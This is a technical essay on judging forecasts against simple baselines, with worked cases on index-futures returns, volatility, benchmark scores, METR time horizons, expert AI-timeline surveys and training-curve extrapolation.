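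#### Many models tried at once

If 60 independent forecasters are each tested at the 5% level and none is better than the baseline, the chance that at least one passes is 95%. Hansen's test of superior predictive ability corrects for this. It compares the largest standardised advantage over the baseline among all the forecasters with the largest that would arise by chance if none were better. The Model Confidence Set removes forecasters one by one until the remaining ones can't be statistically distinguished from the best.

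Both methods estimate chance variation by resampling the data in blocks. The evaluator draws whole days at random, with repeats, until the sample has as many days as the original, then recomputes the error ratio. The evaluator does this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Resampling single forecasts would treat twelve forecasts from the same turbulent day as twelve separate pieces of evidence. Brini uses blocks of 22 trading days because the longest forecasts reach 22 days ahead.

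### How few one-year forecasts AI history contains

The Epoch index covers three and a half years, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to September 2026. An evaluator can make a one-year forecast every month from March 2023 to September 2025, which gives 31 forecasts. But each forecast shares eleven of its twelve months with the next, so at most three cover years that don't overlap. If the forecasters need a year of history before their first forecast, only two separate years remain.

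If each year were a coin flip, a predictor would beat the baseline three years in a row one time in eight. It would need five straight wins to bring that chance below 5%. Correcting for overlap between forecasts can't make up for having only three years of results. For 31 monthly forecasts one year ahead, the small-sample factor shrinks the Diebold–Mariano statistic by 37%, and the standard error depends on eleven correlations estimated from 31 numbers. Block resampling is no better, because three one-year blocks allow only ten different samples.

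Adding benchmarks provides fewer independent cases than the raw count, because the benchmarks' errors are correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, ten benchmarks over three years provide about 5.5 independent cases rather than 30. Shorter lead times provide more cases, but they test a different forecast.

### A worked case: index futures

Financial markets have no such shortage of data. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) is a useful example of a careful comparison, because it includes a frozen plan, a minimum worthwhile gain, tests for many models and a separate control for each apparent success. The models forecast price changes over the next 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes for Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures, which are contracts whose prices follow those share indices. The baseline predicts no change, or a return of zero.

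The main panel has five pretrained models: Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex. Each received the last 400 one-minute bars in one of four forms, as prices, returns, returns divided by recent volatility, or bars that close after a fixed volume of trading instead of a fixed time. Five models, four inputs, four lead times and two markets make 160 combinations. Separate experiments used a sixth model, Kronos, which was pretrained on financial data.

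#### The plan and the main result

Upadhyay froze the plan on 2 November 2026 and did all further development on data from 2023 and 2024. On 4 November, after locking the list of tests and the code, Upadhyay opened the blind data, which run from January 2025 to May 2026 for the Nasdaq contract and to April 2026 for the S&P contract. A final check used 39 days from September and October 2026, after every model had been released.

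The plan also set a smallest meaningful improvement. To count as beating the no-change forecast, a combination needed an error ratio of 0.995 or less, with a 95% interval entirely below 1. The ratio is the sum of the model's absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute returns. For normally distributed errors, a 0.5% cut in error corresponds to an R² of about 1%, and Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin note that published values for daily share returns are typically lower. A model with a small but real signal could therefore have missed the threshold.

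The threshold didn't matter, because none of the 160 combinations beat the no-change baseline, and every one had an interval entirely above 1. With prices as input, the models' errors were 1.9% to 14.5% larger than the baseline's. The best single result came from Chronos-2 on S&P returns five minutes ahead, where its error was 0.7% larger than the baseline's. Hansen's test gave p = 1.000 in both markets, as it must when no forecaster has any advantage. None of the 120 combinations tested on the final 39 days beat the baseline.

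Upadhyay used a ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, as a simple baseline with the same inputs as the models, and fitted it to the transformed returns. None of the 80 combinations with a matching regression beat it. Feeding the models returns instead of prices made some forecasts smaller and more accurate, mostly at five minutes, but never enough to beat a forecast of no change.

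Part of the models' error came from forecasting moves that were too large. On the development data, Upadhyay multiplied the return-based forecasts by the factor that best fit the outcomes, which is close to choosing λ in the encompassing regression in hindsight. The best ratios were then between 0.9965 and 1.002, which still did not meet the threshold.

#### Why other measures suggested skill

The same kinds of forecast looked good on three other measures, and in each case a simpler rule scored higher.

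| Measure | Pretrained model | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of forecast and actual price, Nasdaq, 30 minutes (higher is better) | 0.99969 to 0.99991 | No change: 0.99991 |
| Rank correlation within each day, Nasdaq, 30 minutes (higher is better) | Kronos: 0.188 | Return to the recent average: 0.348 |
| Volatility loss relative to a standard regression, Nasdaq, 5 minutes (lower is better) | Moirai 2.0: 0.971 | Weighted average of recent volatility: 0.955 |

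The correlation of price levels was above 0.9996 for every model and lead time because every forecast starts from the current price, and the price half an hour later is nearly the same. The no-change forecast does at least as well without predicting any movement.

It is harder to notice when the rank correlation is misleading. For each day, Upadhyay ranked the forecasts from that day's origins, ranked the outcomes, and correlated the two. Kronos scored 0.188, but a crude rule that always forecasts a return to the average price of the last 400 minutes scored 0.348. Kronos's errors were also 1.72 times those of a no-change forecast, and its rank correlation with all days pooled was −0.032.

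Prices that move purely at random produce this effect. For example, a rule might forecast a lower outcome when the current price is higher, and be applied at two origins in one day. If the price rises between the origins, the first forecast is higher than the second. The first outcome is that rise, so it is also likely to be higher than the second. If the price falls, both orders reverse. Forecasts and outcomes therefore tend to rank the two origins the same way, but only because the comparison uses the second price, which nobody knew when the first forecast was made. For n origins and one-step price changes with variance σ², Upadhyay proves that the expected covariance is σ²(n − 1)/(2n), which is σ²/4 for two origins.

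As a control, Upadhyay kept the size of every real one-minute return and gave it a random sign, which removes any predictable direction. The crude rule still scored 0.331 on average, about 95% of its score on the real data. Kronos's forecasts correlate at 0.857 with the rule's. Kronos's developers used different rank measures, so this doesn't refute their published figures. The same problem could affect forecasts of AI capabilities if someone ranked forecasts from successive dates in a single benchmark's history.

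The volatility result passed its test under the frozen plan. The standard regression, HAR, predicts volatility from its averages over several past periods. The loss function, QLIKE, penalizes forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high. Predicting half the actual variance gives a loss of 0.31, while predicting double gives 0.19. Moirai 2.0's loss was 2.9% lower than HAR's on Nasdaq futures and 1.9% lower on S&P futures.

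But Moirai's input was returns divided by a weighted average of recent volatility. When Upadhyay used that average alone as the forecast, it beat HAR, a respectable baseline, by 4.5% and 3.2%. Moirai also beat HAR, but its loss was 1.6% and 1.4% higher than the average's, and both intervals exclude equality, so it had no incremental skill over the average.

A daily forecast came closer to success. Kronos's ranking of next-day Nasdaq returns had a correlation of 0.116 with the outcomes on the blind data (p = 0.015), in line with the development data. But trading on its direction earned $4,682 per contract, compared with $13,587 for always buying, and the correlation fell to −0.008 in the final sample. The S&P forecasts passed both tests in that sample, but Upadhyay does not claim this as a discovery because it was one of four results examined after the main test had failed.

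#### What the study could have missed

A negative result is informative only about effects the test could have found. Upadhyay planted signals in artificial series by keeping the real sizes of the returns and making each sign repeat the previous one with a set probability. A signal counted as detected only if the forecast had a lower error than a no-change forecast, a significant difference in squared error and a significant rank correlation. An "oracle" forecast based on the planted process itself provided an upper limit.

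| Market, lead time and chance of repeating the sign | Oracle | Ridge regression | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes, 70% | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes, 80% | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| S&P, 5 minutes, 80% | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Nasdaq, 30 minutes, 80% | 10 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

When the sign repeated less than about 60% of the time, even the oracle rarely passed. The study therefore can't rule out weak signals, which are the most plausible kind in a heavily traded market. A model can also fail all three conditions and still find part of the signal. On the 80% signal at five minutes, the models typically achieved a third to a half of the oracle's reduction in error. The regression had the advantage of training on series from the same process.

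The study can't rule out profitable trading either. For a trader who followed each forecast's direction, the upper limit of the plausible gain exceeded the trading cost in 60% of the Nasdaq combinations and 29% of the S&P ones.

The plan is less secure than "preregistered" suggests. Upadhyay logged it locally with a digital fingerprint of each version but didn't register it with a third party or keep the earlier versions. The blind prices already existed when the plan was written, so outsiders have to trust that nobody looked at them. The data-building scripts had also printed the average and spread of the blind returns on the day of the freeze, and an AI coding agent, not a human reviewer, audited the work. These weaknesses would be more worrying if a few combinations had narrowly passed the threshold. All 160 failed, so small adjustments to the rules couldn't have changed the count.

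Part of the blind period may also precede the training cutoffs of models released during 2025. That would normally help the models, but they still lost. The final sample avoids this problem but is short, and the study covers only two closely related contracts.

### Other financial evaluations

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree on returns but find some gains elsewhere. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin used the returns of five large US companies to test six pretrained models and five neural networks trained on each series. The pretrained models had the lowest error in eight of ten tasks. The paper tabulates ten comparisons with a zero-return forecast, and two were significant, both with p = 0.042. A simple correction for ten tests requires p below 0.005, so neither would remain significant.

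The count of eight wins has another problem. On Apple's log returns, TimesFM 2.5 wins with an average error of 0.0104, but its skill against a zero return is −0.029. Chronos has a larger error, 0.0121, but a skill of +0.005. The zero forecast's error depends only on the returns, so it should be the same in both comparisons, but the published figures imply 0.0101 for TimesFM and 0.0121 for Chronos. Either the two models were tested on different days or the tables contain a mistake, and in both cases ranking the models by raw error is unreliable.

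Volatility is easier to predict than returns, because calm and turbulent periods persist. Brini compared nine pretrained models with eight statistical ones at forecasting the volatility of 50 shares, currencies and futures. The main baseline was Log-HAR, a version of HAR fitted to the logarithm of volatility. Six of the nine pretrained models didn't beat it at any of the three lead times (one, five and 22 days). The smallest of the nine, Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), beat it at all three, with losses 1.6%, 1.1% and 1.2% lower, respectively.

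Much of that advantage came from the overall level of TTM's forecasts. All the models predicted too little variance, but this happened to hurt TTM's score less than the others'. Once Brini rescaled every model's forecasts using its own past errors, TTM no longer beat Log-HAR at one and five days, though it stayed the most accurate at 22 days. An equal mixture of TTM and Log-HAR matched the best single model, because the two make different errors. So TTM adds information that improves a combined forecast, even where it doesn't beat Log-HAR on its own. For an investor who aims for constant volatility, Brini estimates that TTM's advantage is worth a few hundredths of a percent a year before trading costs.

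The largest gains come from Rahimikia and colleagues, who forecast the next-day returns of US shares from 2001 to 2023. The largest Chronos model, used as released, had an R² of −1.4% with 512 days of history and −47% with five days. CatBoost, a decision-tree method trained on financial data, had an R² of −0.03%, so neither model beat a forecast of zero return. But CatBoost ranked the shares well enough that a portfolio buying the tenth with the highest forecasts and betting against the lowest tenth had a Sharpe ratio of 6.39 (the average yearly return divided by its variability). This ranking compares different shares on the same day, so it avoids the bias in the futures study's within-day measure.

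Rahimikia and colleagues then trained smaller versions of the pretrained models from scratch, using only financial data available before each test year. A 20-million-parameter TimesFM trained on global returns and company characteristics reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, above CatBoost's. Replacing the company data with artificial series gave similar gains, so the financial content of the added data can't fully explain the improvement. All these figures ignore trading costs, which are high for a portfolio that changes every day. At a trading cost of 0.4%, the highest the researchers considered, every strategy in their cost tables lost money.

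Upadhyay's review lists two more negative results from 2026. Konat and Sarwas found that four pretrained models didn't outperform a random walk on 19 bond and currency instruments, and Zhong, Fu and Zhu found that such models didn't beat simple volatility rules on 5,000 Chinese shares.

This does not necessarily hold for series with a strong pattern. On computer-network traffic, *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a percentage error of 17% for TimesFM and Chronos-2 ten steps ahead, compared with 22% for ARIMA, a classical statistical model. At 1,800 steps, Chronos-2's error was 28%, and the best of three simple methods exceeded 35%. A random walk with drift exceeded 136%, so a paper that used only that baseline would have reported a skill of about 0.8 for Chronos-2, rather than the roughly 0.2 it has against the best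 simple method.

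## Judging forecasts of benchmark scores and capability trends

The no-change forecast is easy to beat when the target is a record score that keeps rising. It is harder to beat when the target is a fixed model's score, which can go up or down as the questions change. A study's wording doesn't always make clear which kind of score is being forecast. Thomas and colleagues describe their target as "future model performance", but their models are fixed and only the test questions get newer.

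### Fixed models on newer questions

The study used 13 open models from four families. Six also ran with extended reasoning switched on, making 19 model configurations. The twelve data sets contain dated questions, such as patents to classify by subject, medical abstracts to summarise and court opinions to match with the cases they cite. Forecasts were either one year ahead, using at least five years of unbroken history, or one month ahead, using at least twelve months. Two data sets had dates too sparse or unreliable for the monthly test.

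These series don't all move in the same direction. For instance, two versions of GPT-5.6 were better at answering questions about recent news articles than about older ones, but worse at predicting citations in recent scientific papers than in older ones.

The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points. The last column covers LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems, for which Thomas and colleagues used the published scores of 28 models.

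| Forecaster | Next year | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |
| No change | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |

On yearly scores, the no-change forecast has 35% less error than the historical mean, and only Chronos-2 beats it, by 0.06 points (a skill of 0.03). On monthly scores, the no-change forecast has 20% less error than the historical mean, but all five of the more elaborate methods beat it, with skills from 0.12 for the straight line to 0.23 for Chronos-2.

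Sampling noise probably explains much of the difference. A data set with 10,000 questions a year has about 830 a month. For a model that gets 60% of them right, the standard error of the score is 0.5 points over a year and 1.7 points over a month. The no-change forecast carries all of that noise into the next month, while the other methods average some of it out. Yearly scores have less noise to remove, and five or ten past values are too few to estimate even one coefficient well.

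Exponential smoothing averages past scores, with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each step back in time. Its monthly error is within 3% of Chronos-2's, so a rule with essentially one fitted weight achieves nearly all of the pretrained network's monthly gain over the no-change forecast. The best simple rule differs between the two resolutions, but Chronos-2 beats it by about 3% at both.

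On LiveCodeBench, no method beats the no-change forecast, though the straight line is only 0.03 points behind. The no-change forecast has 45.1% less error than the historical mean. This comparison covers at most twelve target months, and all the models are tested on the same problems each month, so it provides far less evidence than the number of models, 28, would suggest.

Contamination could also have made the historical mean a less accurate forecast, because a model that saw the older problems in training would have inflated early scores, which raise the mean. Thomas and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only months after each model's training cutoff, both to make the forecasts and to score them. The no-change forecast still had 39.0% less error than the mean, or 32.9% less when months with more problems were given more weight. Memorised problems may therefore explain part of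 the no-change forecast's advantage, but not most of it.

#### Smaller errors and better choices

People often want forecasts to help them choose between models, but smaller errors don't guarantee better choices. Suppose two models will score 70% and 68%. Forecasts of 75% and 73% are each 5 points too high but rank the models correctly, while forecasts of 69% and 69.5% are off by only 1 and 1.5 points but rank them in the wrong order.

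Thomas and colleagues separated forecast error shared by all 19 models from error specific to each model by subtracting the average error across models in each period. Shared error arises when, for example, an unusually hard month lowers every model's score. A forecast that copies that month is too low for all of them, which doesn't change their order. The error that remains after the subtraction can affect the ranking. On monthly scores, removing the shared error shrinks the no-change forecast's advantage over the historical mean from 19.8% to 3.3%, and Chronos-2's from 38.2% to 23.3%.

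Despite its lower error, the no-change forecast chose the best model less often than the historical mean on monthly data, but it chose better on yearly data. The historical mean's worst failure was on sorting scientific papers by subject, where it picked Llama 3.1 70B in all eleven target years, although Qwen3 32B with reasoning was the best model in ten of them.

After the same subtraction on yearly scores, the no-change forecast improves on the historical mean by 25.5%, slightly more than Chronos-2's 23.0%. Chronos-2's narrow lead in the table therefore comes from errors that don't matter for choosing a model.

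### Predicting a new model from its other scores

Forecasting a new model's scores requires some measure of how capable the model will be, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Within one family of models, scores rise quite regularly with compute, but families differ greatly in the scores they reach with the same compute. BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations to train and scores 31% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question. Qwen1.5-14B took slightly fewer operations and scores 69%.

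Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with a measure of capability taken from scores on standard tests. They collected the results of 77 models from 21 families and looked for a few weighted sums of the scores that would summarise the whole table. Three such sums, called principal components, capture about 97% of the variation, and one alone captures nearly 80%. If p is the score on a harder task and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the components, the forecast is

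ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃.

The main baseline, a compute-only fit, has the same form but uses the logarithm of training compute instead of the three components.

For most tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted both curves to the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the other 30. The tasks included several that other researchers had called "emergent" because small models fail at them and large ones suddenly succeed. The components gave much lower squared errors than compute on these tasks. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The components again did better than compute, although some predictions for a mathematics test without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat inaccurate.

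The preregistered check protects well against choosing a formula that happens to fit the test set, but the baseline is less convincing. It fits a single curve through all the models, ignoring differences between families such as BLOOM and Qwen, so it was likely to do badly. It also uses one input per model, whereas the components draw on up to eight test scores. A fairer baseline would make simple use of the same scores, for example by copying the result of the model with the most similar scores. Ruan and colleagues show why a single test wouldn't be enough: easy tests stop distinguishing strong models, and hard ones can't distinguish weak ones.

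There was no compute baseline for agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in sequence, because developers hadn't disclosed the compute of models such as GPT-4. The held-out models scored more than 10% above those in the training set, so repeating the best earlier score would have been clearly too low. Forecasts from the components came much closer. But the test set was only the top tenth of the models on each benchmark, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and GPT-4 alone on the other.

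All these predictions require the new model's results on the standard tests, so someone has to build and test the model first. The task is closer to filling in a missing score than to forecasting next year's best score.

### Six ways to forecast the record

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement by forecasting capability as well. They compared six methods, each pairing one of two inputs with one of three ways to predict a benchmark score. The inputs are release date and training compute, with compute adjusted for models whose balance of size and training data was not the most efficient.

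The direct route fits an S-shaped curve from the input to the score. The other two routes first fit a straight line from the input to a general measure of capability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score. One uses PC-1, the most important of Ruan and colleagues' components, and the other uses the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

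For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four roughly equal groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and forecast the next, then added that group to the training data and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. The targets were six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. They measured error only on models at the frontier. With release date as the input, a model is at the frontier if no earlier model has a higher score.

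The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

None of the six is a no-change forecast, but the direct curve from release date is close to a trend baseline, because an S-shaped curve in time is a straight line in log-odds. The PC-1 route has a skill of 0.34 relative to that curve, and the Elo route has 0.24. Estimating overall progress from many benchmarks therefore seems to help more than extending each benchmark's own trend.

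That conclusion is tentative because the test has few frontier models and their scores on the six benchmarks are related. The compute and date columns may also cover different models, since a model can be at the frontier for its date but not for its compute.

The missing no-change forecast matters because some test windows were as short as two months. If the record typically rose by less than 8 points between the last training model and the model being forecast, repeating the earlier record would have beaten all six methods. Scoring only the frontier models favours the trend methods somewhat, because it leaves out every release that failed to raise the record, and a forecaster wouldn't know in advance which releases those were.

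#### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks by predicting Elo from release date and scores from Elo. They chose this method, which had come second in the backtest, because most leading models had an Elo rating, while many lacked the scores needed for PC-1. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix, they forecast a January 2026 score of 54% with their own simple scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools) and 87% with the best scaffold anyone had built.

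The best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time was 62.2%. A no-change forecast would repeat that figure, so the forecast of 87% is more accurate if the outcome is above 74.6%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the model in November 2025. Against that score, the forecast was 6.1 points too high and the no-change forecast was 18.7 points too low, for a skill of 0.67. This is one case, and the score comes from the model's own developer. Comparing the forecast with a curve that predicts the same SWE-bench scores directly from release date would better test whether the Elo step helped.

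The 54% forecast is harder to check because someone would have to run newer models in the study's own scaffold, which limits each run to 50 messages. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecasts were 55% with the simple scaffold and 66% with the best one. For RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, the forecast score was 0.73, where 1 is human expert level. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 1 around December 2026, but their 95% interval for that date runs from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

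### METR's time horizon from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5

Some capability measures have no fixed maximum, so their trends can continue longer than trends in a percentage score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster towards the end of that period.

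In METR's January 2026 figures, GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, has a horizon of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days later, on 24 November, and has a horizon of 320 minutes. With a doubling time of D days, the trend forecast for Opus 4.5 is

214 × 2^(109/D).

| Baseline | Forecast (minutes) | Error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 214 | 106 too low |
| Doubling every 207 days | 308 | 12 too low |
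| Doubling every 165 days | 338 | 18 too high |
| Doubling every 131 days | 381 | 61 too high |

A doubling time of 207 days is close to the seven months that METR had published by August 2025. The two faster rates come from METR (2026), which fitted the trend since 2023 on its old set of tasks (165 days) and on a larger new set (131 days). Neither rate was available at the forecast origin.

The 207-day trend has a high skill score here, 0.89 against the no-change forecast, which repeats GPT-5's value. But METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes and includes all four forecasts, so the measurement isn't precise enough to show that the trend forecast was better than no change.

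A longer lead time would make it easier to distinguish the trend forecast from the no-change forecast. The lower limit of the interval is the estimate divided by 1.9, and a horizon that doubles every 207 days takes about 190 days to grow by that factor. If later measurements have similar intervals, the no-change value would fall inside the interval at shorter lead times even if the trend forecast were exactly right. Uncertainty about GPT-5's own horizon makes the necessary lead time longer.

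#### Revisions to the starting value

A forecaster in August 2025 could not have started from 214 minutes, because that figure comes from the task set METR introduced five months later. On the old tasks, METR put GPT-5 at 137 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 289. Starting from 137 minutes, a trend that doubles every 207 days predicts 197 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 92 minutes too low. A forecast of no change is 152 minutes too low. The trend's skill relative to the no-change forecast therefore falls from 0.89 to 0.40, even though the models and growth rate are the same.

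METR also corrected a modelling error in March 2026, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If it lowered both models by the same percentage, the trend forecast would stay about as good in relative terms. If it lowered Opus 4.5 by the full 20% and left GPT-5 unchanged, the outcome would be 256 minutes. The no-change forecast would then miss by 42 minutes and the trend forecast by 52, reversing their ranking. As with the Epoch index, the values for both models should come from the same edition.

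#### The limit of the task set

METR's tasks are now too short for the strongest models. Its February progress report described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new measurements, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the 131-day trend reaches 16 hours in June 2026 and the 207-day trend in October 2026. Above 16 hours, METR can't reliably determine whether a forecast of 20 hours or one of 40 is more accurate.

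A lower bound can be evidence that a forecast was too low. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. By the end of that month, the 207-day trend from Opus 4.5 had reached about 8 hours and the 131-day trend about 10. Both trends appear to have been too low, but the bound doesn't give the size of the error, which a skill score requires.

METR also uses the trend to assess risk. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described the model as an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. It then extended the trend aggressively over the following six months and concluded that, if trends held, further development would pose low risk for the threats it had studied, but it couldn't rule out a significant break in the trend. To improve on this kind of assessment, a learned forecast would have to predict such breaks, or give a narrower range than the trend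 does without being wrong more often.

### Expert panels and trend forecasts

People who forecast AI progress use far more than past scores, so their forecasts also need a baseline. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which respondents predicted when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, measured on METR's benchmark. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

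The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. On METR's old tasks, Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. A rise from 32 minutes to eight hours would be a factor of 15, or 3.9 doublings.

A trend baseline also needs a growth rate that was known when the panel answered. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two forecasters' estimates of the current doubling time as 4 and 4.5 months, down from 5.5 for both. At these rates, a time horizon of 32 minutes in late November 2025 would reach eight hours in March or May 2027. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would do so in March 2028. METR had measured newer models by the time of the survey, so a fuller baseline would start from the latest of them. If the starting value were twice as high for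 the same date, each forecast date would be one doubling time earlier.

Working backwards from the panel's dates shows how much slowing each group's median implies. The ranges run from the start to the end of the median year.

| Group | Median date | Doubling time needed to reach eight hours then |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 6.5 to 9.5 months |
| Experts | 2030 | 12.6 to 15.7 months |
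| Public | 2037 | 34 to 37 months |

The superforecasters' median roughly matches an extension of the seven-month trend that ignores the recent acceleration. The experts' median requires progress three to four times slower than the AI Futures Project estimates. Experts may have good reasons for this, such as limits on chips, power or suitable training data, but their forecast adds information only if the slowdown happens. If the horizon keeps doubling every four or five months, a simple extrapolation will have been more accurate than their forecast.

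It is too early to score these medians, because the earliest, 2028, is still more than a year away. If a model reached the threshold in 2027, that would favour the trend baseline over all three groups, but it wouldn't prove that the panel's probabilities were poor, because an expert whose median is 2030 may still have given 2027 a reasonable chance. A fair comparison needs the full set of probabilities, a spread around the trend forecast and many separate questions. METR will also need longer tasks, because the current set may not reliably show when a model reaches eight hours at 80% success.

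Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider the shortage of resolved forecasts a weakness of the whole field. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers checked it. The report also describes how predicted dates for advanced AI have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year.

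Such revisions allow a test before the target date arrives. If forecasters make full use of what they know, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. When revisions keep going the same way, someone could improve on the latest forecast by assuming that the next revision will too. This is a drift forecast applied to forecasts, and a panel that repeats its questions every year could use it as a baseline. Part of the movement may come from changes in who answered or how the question was worded, so the comparison works best when both stay the same.

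Questions with nearer dates would provide evidence sooner. For the end of 2026, the four-month trend gives an 80% horizon of about 5.3 hours, and the seven-month trend gives about 2 hours. Both are well below METR's 16-hour limit, and they are far enough apart that a reasonably precise measurement could show which trend fits better.

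## Judging forecasts of unfinished training runs

Forecasts of AI capability can take years to resolve. Training runs finish much sooner, and public logs contain thousands of completed runs. An evaluator can therefore hide most of a run's training curve, ask for a forecast of the hidden part and score it immediately.

### The last value of a training curve

The natural baseline for a training curve is its last observed value. According to *Probabilistic Rollouts for Learning Curve Extrapolation Across Hyperparameter Settings* (2019), a model's early performance usually predicts its final performance well. Developers rely on this when they stop a run that is behind the best run so far at the same stage. *Learning to Rank Learning Curves* (2020) describes this comparison as common practice.

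Researchers have extrapolated training curves for decades. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) describes a scheme from 1994 that fitted power laws to the start of a curve to decide whether a network was worth training to the end. Some other methods stop training when the curve becomes too flat. Others use a form of analogue forecasting, comparing the start of the curve with a database of past curves.

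LC-PFN, the curve fitter mentioned earlier, was trained on artificial training curves. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) tested it as a stopping rule against two simple policies. One finishes every run. The other, called patience, stops a run after a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data) without improvement. On one benchmark, patience failed on all three tasks, probably because the curves bend partway through. LC-PFN's artificial curves did not include that shape.

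A forecast that repeats the last observed value is easy to beat on a smooth loss curve, because the loss nearly always keeps falling and the forecast is then too high at every later point. It is harder to beat on reward curves from reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward guides the model's training, because the noise in the first fifth of a run can be as large as the trend. A forecaster who predicts a rise that doesn't come will do worse than one who repeats the last value.

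### The Tea Leaves benchmark

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 language-model training runs. These include 150 pretraining runs, 150 fine-tuning runs, which continue training on chosen examples, and 150 reinforcement-learning runs. The other 232 are community runs by 184 authors on the Hugging Face Hub, a site where people share models. Each run has eight target points after the 20% cutoff, for a total of 5,456 targets. The skill scores are calculated from the geometric mean of the runs' error ratios relative to the last-value baseline.

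The comparison covers 11 language models and several kinds of simpler forecaster. Some of the simpler forecasters fit a formula to the observed curve or, like LC-PFN, extend it with a network trained on artificial curves. Others are time-series foundation models or models trained on past training runs. Many runs belong to sweeps, in which developers vary a few settings and keep the rest fixed. In the main comparison, the training data for forecasters trained on past runs excluded all runs from the test run's sweep.

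#### One run, step by step

One test run trained a very small single-layer model for 1,058 steps. Its loss had fallen to 6.79 by the 20% mark, then fell from 6.20 to 5.14 over the eight target points. A forecast that repeated the 6.79 at every target point would therefore have missed by 1.24 on average. Claude Opus 5, which also received the settings, description and code, missed by 0.045. Its error ratio is 0.045/1.24, or 0.036, and its skill is 0.96.

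A damped trend is another useful baseline. The last observed drop was 0.174 per 2% of the budget, and each drop was roughly 0.8 times the previous one. Continuing that pattern gives the forecasts in the fourth column.

| Share of the budget | Actual loss | Last value | Damped trend | Claude Opus 5 with all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.70 | 6.79 | 6.11 | 5.70 |
| 80% | 5.28 | 6.79 | 6.09 | 5.26 |
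| 100% | 5.14 | 6.79 | 6.09 | 4.98 |
| Average error, all eight points | | 1.24 | 0.59 | 0.045 |

The damped trend has a skill of 0.53. Claude's forecast from the curve alone missed by 0.58, so it did no better than this one-line rule. An undamped straight line would be useless, because extending the last drop to the end of the run gives a negative loss.

### Results on loss and reward curves

The table gives skill scores, with 95% intervals for the comparisons with the last value. "Loss" combines pretraining and fine-tuning. The third column uses a power-law fit as the baseline. This is possible because one geometric average of error ratios can be divided by another.

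| Forecaster | Loss, against last value | Loss, against power law | Reward set, against last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, curve only | 0.71 (0.67 to 0.74) | 0.48 | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.44) |
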